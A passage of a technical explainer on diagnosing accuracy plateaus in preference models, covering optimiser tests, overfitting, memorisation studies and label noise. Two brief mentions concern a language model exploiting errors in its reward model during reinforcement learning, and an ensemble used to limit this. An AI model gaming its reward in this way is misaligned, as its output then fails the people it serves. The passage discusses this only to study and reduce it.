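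| BTPO without the prediction-error weight | 59.1% | 58.5% | 62.1% |
| BTPO | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |

Removing the weight lowered accuracy by 11 points on the first task and 20 on maths, which is strong evidence that the weight matters. The comparison with the 1-or-0 reward is less clear, because models trained that way often failed to give their answer in the required format, and the researchers raised any accuracy below 50% to 50%. BTPO's lead over the ordinary loss is small on the first task, where the test set of 1,000 pairs gives a margin of error of nearly ±3 points. The gain on maths is more convincing, reaching 9.1 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

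Ordinary preference models are trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which already weights each pair's gradient by the prediction error. The lack of this weighting can explain a plateau only if the developer has replaced that loss.

### Tests for an optimisation fault

The quickest test is to train on a few hundred pairs and check whether the model learns to order all of them correctly. In the running example, 50 prompts give 300 pairs. The rankings have no ties or cycles, so some set of rewards fits every pair, and a network with billions of parameters can memorise them. After enough epochs, accuracy should be 100% and the loss below 0.05. The developer should turn off reward penalties for this test, since they can keep the loss high.

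If the loss stays at 0.693, the gradient may not be reaching the parameters, or the software may have truncated both responses before the point where they differ. If training accuracy reaches 100% but the evaluation code reports less on the same 300 pairs, the evaluation code is preparing or scoring the text differently, and padding is a likely cause. Passing the test rules out many bugs, but a learning rate that works for memorising 300 pairs may still be wrong for the full run.

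The next test is a sweep of learning rates, such as 0.000001, 0.000003, 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001. Each run needs its own complete schedule, because a long run stopped early never reaches the low rates at the end. If the best result is at either end of the range, the developer should extend it. Short runs can also miss late progress. In WorldPM, a much larger preference-modelling project, the loss dropped suddenly partway through training.

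The developer should then repeat the best two settings with three to five seeds, changing both the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data. Xie and colleagues' standard errors imply that single runs varied by about 1 point on the RewardBench average and 3 points on Reasoning, if the runs varied independently and by similar amounts under both methods. A 1-point gain from one run could therefore be due to chance. If one seed reaches 72% and another stays near 50%, training is unstable, and it may help to lower the learning rate or raise it gradually at the start, which TRL doesn't do by default. If every seed ends near 72% across a tenfold range of learning rates, the optimiser is probably not limiting accuracy.

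## Overfitting and memorised pairs

If the learning rate and the code are sound, the model may be overfitting. A network with billions of parameters can memorise the order of all 54,000 training pairs in the running example, but memorising them doesn't help it order responses to a new prompt. Developers usually notice overfitting when the held-out loss starts to rise. Held-out accuracy often stays level while this happens, so it isn't obvious whether the model has got worse.

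### How loss can rise while accuracy stays flat

Wider margins alone can raise the held-out loss, as in the earlier example where they grew to 3. To see how, suppose the model orders a share $A$ of held-out pairs correctly and every reward margin has the same size $s$. The loss on a correct pair is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$. The loss on a wrong pair is $\ln(1+e^{s})$, which is exactly $s$ larger, so the average is

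$$L = \ln(1+e^{-s}) + (1-A)\,s.$$

Accuracy is 72% in every row of this table, and only the margins change:

| Size of every margin | Loss on a correct pair | Loss on a wrong pair | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.974 | 0.614 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.593 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.687 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 3.049 | 0.889 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 1.407 |

Beyond a margin of about 1, the loss on correct pairs can fall little further, while the loss on wrong pairs grows almost as fast as the margin. The average loss is lowest when $\sigma(s) = A$, where the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Accuracy and loss can rise together. At a margin of 3, accuracy would have to reach 82% to bring the loss back to 0.593.

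Real margins differ from pair to pair, so a rising loss can also mean that the model has become worse at telling clear pairs from doubtful ones. To separate the two causes, the developer can divide all the rewards by the constant that makes the held-out loss as low as possible, which leaves the order of the responses unchanged. In the example, dividing by 3.2 shrinks margins of 3 to 0.94 and returns the loss to 0.593, so only the scale had grown. If the loss stays high after rescaling, the model has lost some of its ability to tell clear pairs from doubtful ones.

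*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports a similar divergence in ordinary language models, whose accuracy on multiple-choice tests kept improving after their validation loss began to rise. That loss depends on the probability the model assigns to a text, whereas a multiple-choice answer depends only on which option is more probable, and the gap between right and wrong options kept widening. The parallel is partial because a preference model's Bradley-Terry loss already compares two responses, and its rise comes from pairs the model confidently ranks wrongly.

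The best curve for choosing a checkpoint depends on how the developer will use the rewards. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the responses to one prompt, so accuracy is the relevant measure. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between rewards. Tripling every reward has the same effect as dividing the penalty for drifting from the starting model by three, so inflated differences move the language model further from the starting model than the developer intended.

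When several checkpoints have accuracies within measurement error of one another, the one with the lowest held-out loss is the safer choice. If accuracy is still rising by more than the measurement error, the developer can keep the later checkpoint and rescale its rewards. The training loss is a fair guide to performance on new pairs only during the first epoch, when the software computes each pair's loss before the model has learned from that prompt. In later epochs, the training loss also reflects how well the model has memorised the pairs.

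### A single comparison that sends a reward to infinity

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gave an early explanation of why preference models overfit after about one epoch. Its example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times, and the first with the third once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first response should beat either of the others 73% of the time.

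If the best response is compared with the third 1,000 times, it will win close to 73% of the comparisons, and training will recover a margin close to 1 between their scores. If the two are compared only once, the observed share is either 100% or 0%. The loss on that comparison keeps falling as the margin widens, so full optimisation sends the margin to infinity. The third response has a 0.27 probability of winning the single comparison by chance, in which case the fitted model places it infinitely far above the best one.

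Their theorem extends this to any dataset of more than 500 comparisons. For each size, there is a three-response problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted rewards do arbitrarily worse than the true rewards on new comparisons. The 0.09 comes from multiplying the chance that the rare pair appears exactly once (at least 0.36) by the chance that its comparison goes the wrong way (at least 0.26). With more responses that annotators rarely compare, the probability of this failure approaches 1.

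In any real run, the margin stays finite. On one comparison with a fixed learning rate, it grows as the logarithm of the number of updates, so raising it by one takes about 2.7 times as many updates in total. Stopping early therefore avoids most of the harm. Zhu and colleagues also prove that after one gradient step from equal rewards, the responses rank by their wins minus their losses. In the example, the first response has about 460 more wins than losses and the third has at most one, so the first ranks above the third even if it lost their only comparison. A real epoch has hundreds of updates, so this result supports short training only loosely.

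The running example resembles the rare comparison more than the frequent one. Each training response appears in three pairs, all from a single ranking, so the top response always wins and the bottom one always loses. Nothing in a prompt's own data keeps the margins between its responses finite. They are limited mainly because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt, a constraint that the three-response example leaves out.

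Zhu and colleagues propose updating the labels along with the model. Each label $y$ starts at 1 for the annotator's choice. After every epoch, the algorithm mixes it with the model's own prediction,

$$y_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,\sigma(m),$$

and the next epoch uses the loss $-y\ln\sigma(m) - (1-y)\ln\sigma(-m)$. This loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$, which is finite for any label between 0 and 1. With $\beta$ = 0.7, the value in their language-model experiments, a pair that the model already ranks correctly with probability 0.8 gets a new label of 0.86 and a target margin of 1.8. If the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 0.3, the label falls to 0.51 and training pulls the two rewards together.

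The first test of the method was a simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 responses. The loss on new comparisons rose with ordinary training and kept falling with smoothed labels, but the simulation used only one random seed.

They then trained preference models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a public dataset of helpful and harmless responses. They replaced the human labels with choices drawn from a 6-billion-parameter preference model so that the true preferences were known. Ordinary training began to overfit after one to two epochs, while the loss with smoothed labels continued to fall. When a small language model was trained by reinforcement learning against the ordinary preference model, its score from the 6-billion-parameter model began to fall after a few thousand steps. The score kept rising when the smoothed preference model was used instead.

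On a second dataset, of summaries, ordinary training hardly lowered test accuracy, and the two methods had similar losses. Language models trained on each method's rewards still differed clearly, so a flat accuracy curve didn't guarantee equally useful rewards.

Zhu and colleagues prove that if the method ran indefinitely, every label would drift to 0.5 and every response would get the same reward. It works only while the model learns from frequently compared pairs faster than their labels drift. A variant without this drift performed worse and overfitted. In the language-model experiments, the researchers returned to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, so a developer who copies them still needs a validation set. Their simulated annotators made only random errors, whereas real annotators may also make systematic ones.

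### Command A's two-stage training

Cohere had a more severe form of this problem with Command A, the language model it released in 2025. Its preference models memorised their training data so heavily that performance collapsed in a second epoch. Cohere therefore split training into two stages with different data.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | about 4 million of lower quality | about 350,000 of high quality |
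| Source of labels | several preference models combined | strength of human preference, combined models or fixed values |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00004 | 0.000003 |

The first stage lasted one epoch. Both stages used soft labels, which are target probabilities between 0 and 1. In the second stage, the most reliable pairs had a label of 0.999 and reliable ties had 0.5. These labels set target margins of 6.9 and 0, so training stops widening the gap between two responses' rewards once it reaches the target, even for the most reliable pairs. When the combined models' label contradicted the human label, Cohere moved the pair to the first stage.

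The finished preference model scored 92.7% on RewardBench and averaged 72.3% on Zhou and colleagues' RMB benchmark. Cohere changed the data, labels and batch size together, so these scores don't show how much the soft labels contributed.

### Which pairs a model memorises

A loss curve can't show which pairs a model has memorised. Verhoeven and colleagues measured this with counterfactual memorisation, which compares models that trained on a pair with models that didn't:

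$$CM = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{trained on the pair}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair held out}\big].$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a model gives to the annotator's choice, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over models. For each dataset, the researchers trained 25 models on different subsets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and left out of the other five. They kept each person's choices together when assigning them to subsets, so no model was tested on choices by someone whose other choices it had trained on.

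Three invented pairs show how to read the measure:

| Pair | Probability after training on it | Probability when held out | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Memorised | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Never learned | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

The easy pair and the one the model never learned have almost the same CM, so Verhoeven and colleagues analysed the two probabilities separately as well. A high value isn't proof of a fault either, since a model can get a correctly labelled but unusual pair right only by memorising it. (The same is true of a pair with a flipped label.)

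The data were 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment. The researchers deliberately trained for three epochs, well past the best point. Between the end of the first epoch and the end of the third, held-out accuracy fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The training loss dropped abruptly at the start of each new epoch, when the model began repeating pairs it had already seen. These drops are the clearest sign of memorisation in an ordinary training log.

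Most pairs got high probabilities whether or not the model had trained on them, and strongly memorised pairs were rare. To find out what set those pairs apart, Verhoeven and colleagues annotated every response for 84 features, such as length, politeness, emotion and refusal. They then trained a small network to predict each pair's CM from these features and from what the datasets recorded about the people and the language models. The network explained 39% of the variation in CM on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment.

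Strength of preference was among the best predictors on both datasets. When a PRISM participant had rated two responses far apart, models that had trained on the pair gave the right choice a much higher probability. On held-out pairs, the rating gap made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that training uses memory on easy pairs, where widening the margin lowers the loss at no risk, even though memory is needed more for subtle and disputed pairs. One possible mechanism is that pairs of very different responses produce larger updates, as Xie and colleagues found.

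Part of the PRISM result may come from the training method. The loss included a rating-gap term that encourages wider margins on clearer preferences, and this alone would raise probabilities on those pairs after training. The Community Alignment models were trained without this term and showed the same pattern. But the Community Alignment dataset has no ratings, so the researchers had to estimate strength of preference from prompts that several people had answered.

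The preference models also learned shortcuts. In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which of the 21 language models had written each response. The preference models came to favour the style of the language models that participants liked most, which works on average but fails when someone prefers a response from an unpopular one. The preference models did much worse on such pairs unless they had trained on them, so they had memorised the exceptions. Favouring particular models' styles can raise accuracy on held-out PRISM pairs but help little with responses from a newer language model.

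Length and refusals followed the same pattern. On unseen pairs, the models tended to favour the longer, more complex or more compliant response, and they memorised pairs where people had preferred the other. A second analysis, which found features automatically instead of starting from a list, gave the same result. In the most memorised PRISM pairs, the preferred response was usually short and sometimes a single word.

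One language model wrote all the Community Alignment responses, so the preference models couldn't use authorship as a shortcut. Memorisation was instead high for annotators with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues interpret this as the models memorising a trace of how the dataset was collected. The measure can't rule out the simpler explanation that these annotators chose less consistently or had different tastes, because a model would have to memorise such choices too.

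The experiments used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and trained only matrices added to it, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Most earlier research finds that LoRA memorises less than full training at the same level of performance, so the results may understate memorisation. The researchers repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model and fewer training runs, and the pairs' scores correlated strongly between the two sizes. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs. The researchers draw no conclusion about models above 10 billion parameters. Individual scores are noisy because each pair has only five held-out results. The analysis finds associations and does not establish causes.

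### How long to train and what to add

Preference models are usually trained for one epoch, which InstructGPT's developers also chose. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that Bradley-Terry models trained for longer had much higher validation loss and lower RewardBench scores. RewardBench measures accuracy, so wider margins can't fully explain those results. Training for one epoch also takes less compute, but with little data or a low learning rate, it may end before the model has learned all it can from the data.

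Other teams found no harm in training for more than one epoch. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias, the researchers trained until held-out accuracy stopped rising, usually after one to two epochs. Accuracy was not significantly lower even after five. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) describes LoRA runs on 400,000 pairs in which validation loss levelled off during the second epoch and didn't improve in the third. For full fine-tuning, which overfits more easily, the researchers kept to one epoch.

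In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models on many combinations of starting model and data. Eight of the 18 models they list as the best for their combination had trained for two epochs, which suggests that a second epoch did not reliably help or hurt. Several of the preference models that worked well in reinforcement learning had also trained for more than one epoch.

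*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that an ensemble, a group of preference models whose rewards the developer combines, needed at least three epochs of training per model, rather than one, to stop the language model from exploiting errors in the reward. This result concerns protection during reinforcement learning and gives no reason to expect longer training to raise pairwise accuracy.

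The results conflict partly because the teams measured different things. In the same run, loss can rise after one epoch while accuracy holds for five. LoRA also slows memorisation, and shuffling a prompt's pairs into separate batches speeds it up. These differences don't fully explain the conflict, since HelpSteer2-Preference reports lower benchmark scores and Cohere reports a collapse. The number of epochs is therefore worth testing on each dataset.

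Early stopping avoids having to choose the number of epochs in advance. The developer evaluates the model several times per epoch and keeps the best checkpoint. In the running example, ten evaluations per epoch would require scoring 40,000 responses. Training scores only 36,000 per epoch, but each takes about three times as much compute because training also computes gradients, so evaluation would add a little over a third to the training compute. If the best checkpoint comes halfway through, a new run with a learning-rate schedule that ends at that point may do better.

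Regularisation limits what the network can memorise during training. LoRA does this by training fewer parameters. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* instead keeps the language model's ability to write text and adds a text loss to the preference loss. In its simplest form, the text loss is the negative log probability of the preferred response, so the hidden states must remain useful for predicting words and can't specialise entirely in ranking the training pairs. When the weight on the text loss was well tuned, one variant beat the ordinary preference model with both 400,000 and 40,000 training pairs. If any regulariser is too strong, it stops the model learning real distinctions as well as accidental ones.

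Soft targets directly limit how far margins grow, and they are best justified when the developer has real evidence of how uncertain each label is. If a prompt's responses have been ranked four times and the rankings split 3–1 on a pair, that pair can be given a label of 0.75, which sets a target margin of 1.1. Labels from the model itself, as in Iterative Data Smoothing, require no extra annotation but can reinforce the model's errors. Either kind of label may improve the loss considerably without changing accuracy.

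In the running example, no checkpoint does better than 72%, so early stopping can't raise the plateau. Early stopping would help if accuracy had peaked and then fallen, as it did by 2 to 3 points in Verhoeven and colleagues' runs. Memorisation during the first epoch could still be holding the peak down. To test this, the developer can repeat the run with LoRA, a text loss or soft labels, using the same prompts and several seeds. If none of them raises the best held-out accuracy by more than about 1.8 points, the threshold estimated earlier for two separately trained models, there is no clear sign that overfitting is causing the plateau.

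## Training on noisy labels

If accuracy stays at 72% despite better optimiser settings and stronger regularisation, the cause may be label noise, meaning recorded preferences that differ from what most qualified annotators would choose. Some of these errors are random, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button, and more data can overcome them. More data can't overcome the errors of an annotator who favours the longer answer when most qualified annotators would not, because those errors all lean in the same direction.

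### Wrong labels in the test set

Wrong labels in the held-out set change the measured accuracy without changing the model. Suppose a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong at random, and the model orders a share $A$ of the pairs correctly. It gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong, so

$$A_{\text{measured}} = A(1-e) + (1-A)e = e + (1-2e)A.$$

If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a measured accuracy of 72% means a true accuracy of 77.5%. If 20% are wrong, it means 86.7%. Correcting the labels on the 1,000 held-out prompts would show the true accuracy at about a ninth of the cost of correcting those on the 9,000 training prompts, but it would not improve the model, as correcting the training labels can.

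The formula assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels. If the same annotators labelled both the training and test sets and share a bias, the model can learn that bias, which makes measured accuracy too high.

### What random flips do to training

Let $q$ be the share of annotators who prefer the first response in a pair. If each label flips with probability $f$, the share of labels favouring that response becomes

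$$q' = (1-f)\,q + f\,(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q' - \tfrac12 = (1-2f)\left(q - \tfrac12\right).$$

As long as $f$ is below one half, $q'$ stays on the same side of one half as $q$, so the better response still wins most of the labels. Its lead shrinks by the factor $1-2f$. The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, which gives these figures for pairs that are fairly close:

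| Labels flipped | Lead that remains | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 50% | none | no amount is enough |

The factor is larger for clear-cut pairs (about 16 when 90% of annotators agree and 30% of labels are flipped), but those pairs need few labels to begin with.

If 30% of the labels were flipped, the 9,000 training prompts in the running example would be about as useful as 1,440 clean ones. The loss of accuracy could still be modest. The reduction is a factor of 6.3, or about 2.6 halvings, and Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of OpenAI's summarisation data added 1.1 points. At that rate, the flips would lower accuracy by about 3 points.

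Flipped labels also shrink the reward margins. If 90% of annotators prefer a response, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2. If 30% of the labels are flipped, only 66% favour that response, and the margin with the lowest loss falls to 0.7.

### Errors that lean one way

Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.5 in true reward, but B is 200 words longer, and the annotators' taste for length is worth 0.4 per 100 words. They then choose as if B were better by 0.3, and pick it 57% of the time. The table compares this with 30% random flips on the same pair. It gives the chance that most of the labels favour A, the better response:

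| Number of labels | Random flips | Taste for length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 7% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | almost 0% |

If labelers favor longer responses, collecting more labels makes a preference model more confident in the wrong answer. The model pools evidence across pairs, and it picks up a bias toward length easily because that bias is the same on every prompt.

If the test labels come from the same annotators as the training labels, learning a bias they share, such as a preference for longer responses, raises held-out accuracy. Shared bias is therefore an unlikely cause of a plateau, though it makes the 72% accuracy a less reliable measure of response quality. A developer can check for a length bias by splitting the held-out pairs by whether the annotators preferred the longer or the shorter response. If accuracy is 85% when they preferred the longer one and 50% when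 they preferred the shorter, the model is probably relying on length. Longer answers are sometimes better, so a developer would need fresh judgements to tell whether the labels are wrong.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Shen and colleagues flipped training labels in four datasets: UltraFeedback, Anthropic's HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless conversations), LMSYS's collection of users' votes between chatbots, and a safety dataset called SafeRLHF. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each model kept with 30% of the labels flipped.

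| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

The reported figures are percentages of peak accuracy, and guessing scores 50%, which weakens the claim that the datasets are extremely noise invariant. A model that keeps 90% of a 70% peak scores 63%, so it has lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. Llama 2 kept 78.9% of its peak on HH-RLHF, which could be little better than guessing. If its peak was 65%, it ended at 51%.

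Shen and colleagues don't say whether they flipped the evaluation labels too. The high figures suggest they didn't, because a model with 70% accuracy would have scored 58% on flipped labels, or 83% of its peak.

The models' stated probabilities moved towards 50% as the noise increased, as the derivation predicts. This improved calibration, which Shen and colleagues measured by grouping predictions with similar probabilities and averaging the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. For UltraFeedback, where the original model was overconfident, the gap fell from 0.183 without added noise to 0.086 with 30% of the labels flipped. The smaller gap doesn't mean that the model had learned more, because a model that gave every pair 50% would have no calibration error on this measure. Rescaling the rewards can also improve calibration, without damaging any labels.

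In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) also defined the noise rate as the share of labels flipped at random. They compared PaTaRM, a preference model that writes its own criteria for each response before scoring it, with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same pairs. With 10% to 20% of the labels flipped, the Bradley-Terry model's best RewardBench accuracy declined steadily, whereas PaTaRM's was higher than without noise. The researchers suggest that mild noise stops PaTaRM from relying on shortcuts, but they didn't test this directly.

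When 50% of the labels were flipped, the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy fell to chance, while PaTaRM's dropped and then partly recovered. Labels flipped half the time carry no information about which response is better, so PaTaRM can't have learned this from them. The recovery must come from abilities it had before this stage of training.

Jian and colleagues also tested a judge that reads both responses together and names the better one. Its RewardBench accuracy during training was:

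| Labels flipped | Start | Step 64 | Step 96 | Step 128 | Step 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.4% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 81.4% | 84.0% | 86.0% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 81.4% | 51.7% | 50.6% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

The run with 20% of its labels flipped reached the same accuracy later, which fits the idea that random noise mainly increases the amount of data needed. A developer who stopped both runs at step 64 would have seen a 2-point gap and might have concluded that the flipped labels had lowered the plateau.

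In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used labels with seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their noise rates aren't comparable to flip rates. In one test, they replaced a share of the labels with a level drawn at random from all seven. A replaced label has a 3 in 7 chance of having the correct sign, so a 25% noise rate reverses far fewer preferences than flipping 25% of the labels would. In the other test, they moved labels one level up or down at random.

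| Noise at a rate of 25% | Preferences reversed | Preferences turned into ties | Lead that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 25% | none | 50% |
| Random replacement | 10.7% | 3.6% | 75% |
| One-level shift | none | some slight ones | almost all |

The random-replacement runs, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged as follows:

| Labels replaced | Flip rate with the same effect on the lead | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
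|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance with 25% label noise matches the clean baseline. That holds for RM-Bench, but the RewardBench average fell by 3.9 points. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since results seem to vary by a few points for reasons other than label noise. With shifted labels, for example, RewardBench accuracy was higher at a noise rate of 100% (84.6%) than at 75% (80.8%).

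The one-level shift did little harm even when it affected every label. The shift goes up as often as down and can't reverse a preference, yet the researchers call it systematic and credit the method with handling the bias. A consistent bias toward longer responses would be a much harder test.

### When close pairs attract the errors

Real annotators make more mistakes on close pairs, so flipping labels uniformly is convenient for an experiment but unrealistic. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the chance of a correct label as $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap between the two true rewards and $\beta$ is the annotator's ability. At $\beta = 0$ the annotator guesses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the labels approach perfect accuracy.

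In the earlier example of four responses with true rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, an average of 18% of the labels are wrong when $\beta = 1$. The table compares this noise with flipping 18% of correct labels uniformly, using the same rule for data as before.

| Reward gap | Wrong labels, errors on close pairs | Data needed | Wrong labels, uniform flips | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 4.7 times | 18% | 2.5 times |
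| 2 | 12% | 1.7 times | 18% | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 5% | 1.2 times | 18% | 2.5 times |

Real noise of this kind barely affects easy distinctions between responses but makes fine ones much harder to learn. Accuracy would climb quickly while the model learns the easy distinctions, then slow almost to a stop, which looks like a plateau. The model can still learn the order of the responses, because the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model with every reward multiplied by $\beta$.

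Annotator ability, $\beta$, and the spread of the responses' true rewards affect label quality in the same way. Sun and colleagues consider the case where one language model writes both responses and their true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. They calculate that 67.5% of labels are correct when $\beta s = 1$ and 77.8% when $\beta s = 2$. A developer could get this improvement by doubling either $\beta$ or $s$.

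They also propose comparing responses to different prompts, and prove that under fairly general conditions this increases the average gap in reward between the responses and makes the labels more accurate. More accurate labels on pairs with wide gaps don't necessarily teach a model to rank similar answers, though. In their analysis, a network recovers the true rewards better from relatively close pairs, because an almost certain choice gives little information about the size of the gap.

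### Changing the loss

Label smoothing gives every recorded choice the same soft label, $1-\varepsilon$, instead of 1. The resulting loss equals the average loss a pair would have if its label were flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, so smoothing is equivalent to adding label noise and averaging over it. Like Command A's soft labels and Iterative Data Smoothing, it keeps margins finite (2.2 at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1). It can also improve calibration, but it doesn't recover the signal that wrong labels have removed.

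A stronger correction is to model the flipped labels in the loss. If the developer believes that a share $f$ of the labels is wrong, the probability of the recorded choice is $(1-f)\sigma(m) + f\sigma(-m)$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes a pair's margin upwards when $\varepsilon$ and $f$ are both 0.1.

| Current margin | Bradley-Terry | Label smoothing | Loss that models flips |
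|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 |

At a margin of −5, the model gives the label a very low probability of being correct. The first two losses still produce a large gradient toward the label, while the third produces very little. The small gradient helps if the label is wrong, but if the label is right and the pair is just difficult, the model stops learning from the most useful kind of example. The third loss is therefore risky early in training or when $f$ is a guess.

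Another option is to collect several labels per pair and use the vote share as the target. This improves each label but may not be the best use of a budget. With 30% random errors, the majority of three annotators is still wrong 21.6% of the time. By the rule above, such a pair is worth about two single-label pairs but needs three labels. Labelling more pairs once is therefore better for training when new pairs cost little to produce. Repeated labels are easier to justify for a test set, because judging the model requires a reliable answer.

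### Using the strength of a preference

An annotator who records a preference as slight has marked it as less certain. The simplest way to use this information is to turn each level of preference strength into a target probability, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 from strongest to weakest. Afsharrad and colleagues object that such numbers are arbitrary and that developers have to choose them again for each rating scale.

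Their alternative learns the boundaries between levels. Thresholds divide the possible reward margins into ranges, one for each level, and the probability that an annotator chooses a level is

$$P(\text{level}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{upper}} - m) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{lower}} - m),$$

where $\zeta_{\text{lower}}$ and $\zeta_{\text{upper}}$ are the ends of its range. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With invented thresholds, the targets would be:

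| Label | Range of margins | Margin with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 |
| Better | 1.5 to 3 | 2.25 |
| Significantly better | above 3 | no limit |

A label of slight preference pulls the margin towards 1 but no further, so a wrong label at this level does limited damage. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the network, and a penalty on large thresholds keeps both the thresholds and the rewards from growing without limit.

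They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Averaged over the six combinations, the results were:

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds, same in both directions | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Loss multiplied by strength | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Margin set by strength | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Fixed target probabilities | 73.8% | 59.9% |

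Learned thresholds did best on average, but they beat the best of the three simpler methods in only 7 of the 12 comparisons. In the other 5, a developer who tried all three simpler methods would have done at least as well.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that their model's average margin on the RewardBench pairs it ranked wrongly was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Much of this difference could come from the scale of their model's rewards, which the penalty on thresholds keeps small. The ratio of each model's margins on wrongly ranked pairs to its margins on correctly ranked pairs would be more informative.

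Some datasets have no strength ratings, but they may contain clues such as how long the annotator took. These clues are hard to compare between people, because a slow reader's quick decision may take longer than a fast reader's hesitation. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore compare them only within a group, such as the choices of one annotator. They sort the pairs in each group from the strongest preference to the weakest, then apply the Plackett-Luce model to the pairs' margins instead of to responses. A fictitious last item with a margin of 0 makes sure that every preferred response should score higher than the rejected one:

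$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{m_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{m_j}}.$$

With one pair in the group, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. Suppose a group has one pair with a strong preference and one with a weak preference. If the strong pair has a margin of 2 and the weak pair has a margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.78. Swapping the margins raises the loss to 1.93, even though both pairs are still in the right order and the total Bradley-Terry loss is 0.60 in both cases.

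Kaufmann and colleagues tested three clues to preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, and repeated each experiment with 30 random seeds. Ranking pairs by how far the annotators agreed raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry, and matched Bradley-Terry's final result with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the annotators' own statements of strength added 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Response time did poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair.

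The 30% reduction is in the number of pairs, but each pair needed four annotators to measure agreement. Training on the four votes as a soft label would be a natural baseline because it uses the same information, but the main comparison is with Bradley-Terry. Even random strength rankings improved accuracy on MultiPref's test set over three epochs of Bradley-Terry training, so part of the benefit on that test set comes from regularisation. This improvement did not carry over to RewardBench 2.

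### Filtering and its effect on the test

Developers can also remove suspicious pairs. To prepare data for reinforcement learning, Jian and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter language model judge each pair eight times and kept the pairs it got right one to six times. This removed pairs that were too easy and those the model always got wrong, which may be mislabeled. They also discarded every pair from one source because of strong spurious correlations, a reasonable response to systematic errors.

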